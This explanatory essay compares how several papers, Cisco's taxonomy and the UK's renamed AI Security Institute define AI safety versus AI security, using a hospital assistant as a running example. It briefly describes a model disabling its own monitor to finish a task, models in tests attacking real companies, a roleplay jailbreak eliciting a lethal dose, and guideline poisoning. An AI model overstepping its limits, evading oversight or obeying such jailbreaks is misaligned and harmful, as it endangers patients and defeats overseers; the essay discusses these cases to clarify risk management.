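Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue for keeping safety and security as separate terms. They use both words in their narrow senses, where safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns intentional attacks. A security problem therefore involves something worth attacking, an adversary, and a weakness the adversary can exploit, while a safety problem can arise without an adversary.

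Their main reason is that accidents and attacks need different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. Alice can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob can recompute it to see whether noise has changed the message. The checksum fails against Eve, who deliberately alters the message and computes a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, which requires a key that only Alice and Bob have. An engineer who treats Eve as noise will choose the checksum, and Bob will accept a forged message.

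The example supports the distinction in only one direction. An authentication code also detects noise, so preparing for Eve protects against both, while preparing only for noise gives almost no protection against Eve. But neither tool catches a mistake Alice made before sending. If she types 50 milligrams instead of 5, the code only confirms that Bob received the 50 she sent.

Lin and colleagues also expect clearer terms to help funders and regulators. A hacker may be able to disable the brakes of a self-driving car that handles ordinary traffic well, and a medical system that keeps its records confidential may still give biased diagnoses. A regulator who asked only whether these products were "safe", without saying in which sense, could miss either problem.

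### Two terms, divided by who sets the standard

Singhal (2026) also wants to keep the terms separate, but for a different reason. *The Conscience Fallacy* examines frontier safety frameworks, documents in which AI companies set capability thresholds for their own models and promise certain safeguards once a model crosses one.

Singhal defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of standards. Society's current values determine what is tolerable, and designers must allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee. For security, Singhal uses a definition from computing, in which a system's owner writes a policy that divides the system's possible states into authorised and unauthorised ones, and security mechanisms enforce that policy.

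Under these definitions, safety depends on the whole system, including the people who use it, while security often concerns the boundary around one component. Safety engineers can stop reducing a risk once society tolerates what remains, at least until conditions change. Security teams facing an adversary who keeps adapting have no such natural stopping point, so the owner has to decide how much security is enough.

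Singhal concludes that frontier safety frameworks mostly provide security. The developer writes the thresholds, tests whether the model stays within them, and decides whether its own safeguards are enough. Meta's framework, for example, allows development to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides what is acceptable. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its developer has built a conscience into the model, the most visible component.

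The hospital example shows why this might matter. The vendor's medical model could pass all the vendor's tests by refusing every forbidden request and never exceeding its permissions, and a tired nurse might still act on a wrong dose. Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends partly on how many nurses are on duty and who checks prescriptions, which those tests don't measure.

Developers could reply that their frameworks already consider how people will use a model and assign responsibility for the risks. Singhal accepts that the model is a reasonable place to start and that restricting its tools can reduce real harm. The paper's claim is about what these measures should be called, so it gives no evidence that the frameworks fail. Replacing the developer's standard with society's would also require someone to set that standard, and there is no agreed limit on how many invented doses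 a hospital may tolerate.

The two papers that favour separation would also classify some faults differently. Suppose a model disables its own monitor to finish a task, with no outsider involved. Lin and colleagues would call this a safety failure because it comes from the model's misaligned objectives, while Singhal would call it a security failure because the model entered a state that its developer's policy prohibits. Asking people to "separate safety from security" is therefore incomplete without definitions of both terms.

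### One process with two aims

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) want organisations to manage safety and security together but distinguish them by what each protects. Safety prevents a system from harming the outside world, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. Both fail if an attacker breaks the system and it then injures somebody.

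Safety and security lead to different mathematical objectives. Engineers working on safety usually try to minimise the average loss over the situations they expect, while engineers working on security try to minimise the largest loss an adversary can cause.

Suppose one question in a million makes the assistant recommend a fatal dose. If staff ask 1,000 questions a day, they will meet that question about once every three years. An attacker who knows the wording can trigger the fault every time. A team that measures only the average failure rate will not notice the difference, because the average looks excellent in both cases.

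This distinction also prevents people from dismissing useful safeguards. Refusal training reduces accidental harm even though determined users can get around it. A hidden watermark can help people recognise AI-generated text when nobody is trying to conceal its origin, but an adversary may be able to remove it by rewording the text. Qi and colleagues warn that policymakers may write rules suited to cases without an adversary and expect them to stop adversaries too.

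The aims of safety and security sometimes conflict. For example, adversarial training can improve a model's worst-case results while lowering its accuracy on normal inputs. A team responsible only for security might consider this a success, even though doctors using the model would get more wrong answers in their everyday work. Somebody has to weigh the gain against the loss, which is difficult if safety and security have separate managers and budgets.

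### How Cisco joins them

Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells security products, has put AI safety and AI security into one taxonomy. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity throughout the lifecycle. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and transparently, in line with human values.

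Chang and colleagues include accountability in their definition of security, which is unusual. They do so because agents act with permissions that people have delegated to them, so people must be able to trace and control what the agents do. Under this definition, the hospital has a security problem if it cannot reconstruct why its assistant cancelled an appointment, even if nobody attacked the assistant.

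The taxonomy has two parts. One lists 19 objectives an attacker might have, 40 techniques for achieving them, and 112 more specific subtechniques. The other lists 25 kinds of harmful content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice. Testers can combine the two by checking whether each of the five jailbreak subtechniques produces each kind of content, which makes 125 combinations. A security team that tested only whether a jailbreak "worked" might miss that a model refuses requests for malware but gives dangerous medical advice.

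The full list combines safety and security less neatly. Chang and colleagues write that harmful content does not necessarily result from an attack, yet their appendix puts all 25 kinds of it, out of 112 subtechniques, under an attacker's objective called "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content". The catalogue of attacks therefore includes profanity and a dose that the model invents for an honest nurse. Anyone who used this list to count attacks would include some events that had no attacker.

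Cisco's report compares five groups of frameworks on seven points, and only Cisco's own gets a "yes" on every one. Cisco was assessing its own work and has an interest in showing that existing frameworks are too narrow, but its taxonomy may still be useful for planning tests.

### Three cases

The table applies these definitions to three faults in the hospital's assistant:

| Fault | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Chang and colleagues | Does intent change the repair? |
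|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks the assistant | Security | Security; also safety if the answer causes harm | Jailbreak, plus the kind of content produced | Hardly, for the model; yes, for dealing with the user |
| Somebody poisons a guideline and the assistant repeats the false dose | Security | Both | Poisoning of a knowledge base, plus misinformation | Yes, after the first correction |
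| The assistant invents a dose and nobody attacked it | Safety | Safety | Harmful content, under an attacker's objective | Yes; there is no intruder to find |

A user might jailbreak an assistant by asking it to play a pharmacist in a novel and getting it to reveal a lethal dose of a common drug. Qi and colleagues argue that the restriction is itself something to protect, so its failure is a security failure even when the answer does no damage. They are replying to some critics who say jailbreaks matter little because the resulting answers, such as instructions for a bomb, are too naive to be useful. Studying jailbreaks early also prepares developers for models whose answers would be more dangerous. That argument has become stronger since 2024, as models have become capable of breaking into real companies.

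Intent is hard to apply here because a bored student and a poisoner could type the same words and get the same answer. Qi and colleagues call such casual users a grey area and give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved offensively in 2016 after users provoked it. The developer would repair the model the same way for the student and the poisoner, with more refusal training or a better filter. The hospital would respond to the two very differently, but it would have to learn their intentions from something other than the prompt.

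The label can also affect who is liable for harm. In the United States, according to Qi and colleagues, a company that installed no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes. If the company followed best practice but a user got past its guardrails, a court might find that the user's action broke the causal link between the company and the harm. They stress that this law is unsettled, partly because the industry has no agreed standard for resisting such attacks.

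In the earlier example of the poisoned document, somebody changed a dose in a guideline from 5 to 50 milligrams. Lin and colleagues would call this a security failure if an outsider did it deliberately, and a safety failure if a pharmacist mistyped the number. The document, the answer and the danger to the patient are the same in both cases. The hospital would also start by doing the same thing, which is to restore the correct dose and find every patient who may have received the wrong one.

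After that, intent matters a great deal. An attacker may have changed other guidelines, so the hospital must check them all, close the account the attacker used and find out how they got in. Signing every guideline would block changes by outsiders but not the pharmacist's mistake, because the pharmacist would sign the wrong number. To catch that mistake, the hospital needs a second person to check each change. Comparing every dose with an independent drug database would catch many wrong doses from either cause.

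The hospital will usually discover the wrong dose before it knows who changed it. If it waits to classify the incident as safety or security before choosing a team, it loses time when patients are most at risk.

When the assistant invents a dose, most of the definitions call this a safety problem. Lin and colleagues use wrong medical advice, caused by limits in the training data, as an example of one. Passwords and signatures do not help, because there is no attacker to stop. The hospital needs a model that declines to answer when it is uncertain, and a check against a reliable source. That label leads to the right tools, which is good evidence that distinguishing safety from security has practical value.

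Lin and colleagues' definition is a less clear guide to the remedy when a model causes harm by its own actions. Nobody asked the Claude models in Anthropic's tests to attack real companies, so the definition classes those intrusions as a safety failure. Better training is part of the remedy, but properly isolating the tests, an ordinary security measure, would have prevented the intrusions.

### What Britain's change of name did

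The UK government has used both "safety" and "security" in the name of the same organisation. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study and test advanced AI. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), put both safety and security in scope. It defined AI safety as preventing harms from AI, "deliberate or accidental", and AI security as protecting AI systems from malicious actors. The institute's first evaluations were to cover dangerous uses, effects on society (including biased outputs and systemic discrimination), the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

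On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks the institute would study. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, but would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

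In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote that other programmes in the department would deal with bias. The letter still covered risks that come "from the models themselves", with no malicious user. The press release quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, because that paper listed bias and discrimination among the things to evaluate.

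The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports critics' concern that the government was moving from safety towards national security. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing", according to UKTN (2025).

"Security" in the new name also means something different from the 2023 definition. Somebody who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud does not attack the chatbot. Under the founding paper, this was a safety matter, because safety included deliberate harm. After February 2025 it became a security matter, because "security" now referred mainly to protecting the country and its citizens from people who misuse AI.

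Accidents remain part of the AI Security Institute's work. Its *Our Research Agenda* covers systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, and risks to health from unreliable AI outputs. A hospital assistant that invents a dose could therefore be relevant, though the institute studies such problems across society and would not inspect one hospital's assistant. By June 2026 the institute also listed alignment and control among its research areas. In March 2026 a minister told Parliament that it was studying whether models tend to take misaligned actions, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The institute also supports the Alignment Project, which is distributing up to £27 million for research.

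Singhal cites the institute's renaming as an open shift from safety to security, but the published scope only partly supports this. The government explicitly removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus but kept harmful behaviour by models, even when no attacker is involved. The scope also does not guarantee access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute, whatever its name, cannot legally compel companies to share them.

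### What each choice costs

A merged term can make political control look like protection. China's content rules list incitement to subvert state power alongside privacy violations and inaccurate medical information. If a company reports that its model's "security" has improved, a reader cannot tell whether the model leaks fewer records or avoids more political subjects. A private company can also mix the two without a government order. Cisco, for example, includes "Social Division and Polarization" in its list of harmful content. A heated but truthful argument about closing a hospital might fit that description, depending on how someone writes the filter.

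This concern is serious, but the evidence for it covers only labels and lists. None of the four works measures whether a merged term leads to more censorship, and a government that wants to control speech can do so under another heading. The British example is evidence against the concern, because ministers adopted the word "security" while saying that freedom of speech was outside the institute's focus. A company could reduce the problem by reporting political content rules separately and naming the authority that requires them.

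A merged term can also make cooperation between countries harder. Qi and colleagues write that the United States often found it easier to share techniques for nuclear safety than for nuclear security, because security details could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Russian, like Chinese, has a single word for safety and security. Negotiators who agree to share "AI safety" methods may therefore mean different methods. Countries could also withhold harmless advice about accidents because they want to keep information about attacks secret.

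Splitting the terms creates a different danger, because each team may assume the other has a problem covered. In an example from Qi and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration already required medical device manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance to make sure they also considered cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. Research funding has similar boundaries. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on defending them against adversaries, while a separate military programme funded such defences.

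Using one broad term can lead to the same neglect. Qi and colleagues searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of those five in a discussion of AI security. Word counts are a crude measure, since a report can cover attacks without using the word "security". Still, like the medical device rules, these counts suggest that people can overlook part of what a broad term covers, so safety and security both need to be named.

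There is less disagreement about how to organise the work than about how to define the terms. Lin and colleagues want separate definitions but call for unified risk management, with teams that include safety engineers and cybersecurity experts. Singhal points to other industries that already engineer safety and security together, and to a method by Young and Leveson that starts with unacceptable losses and works back to the rules needed to prevent them.

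The hospital could start with one such loss, a patient receiving a dangerous dose. It could require an independent check before anyone acts on a dose from the assistant, and make one person responsible for that check. The rule would apply whether the error came from a jailbroken answer, a poisoned guideline or an invented number. Investigators could later record whether anyone had caused the fault on purpose, and revise that record if new evidence appeared.
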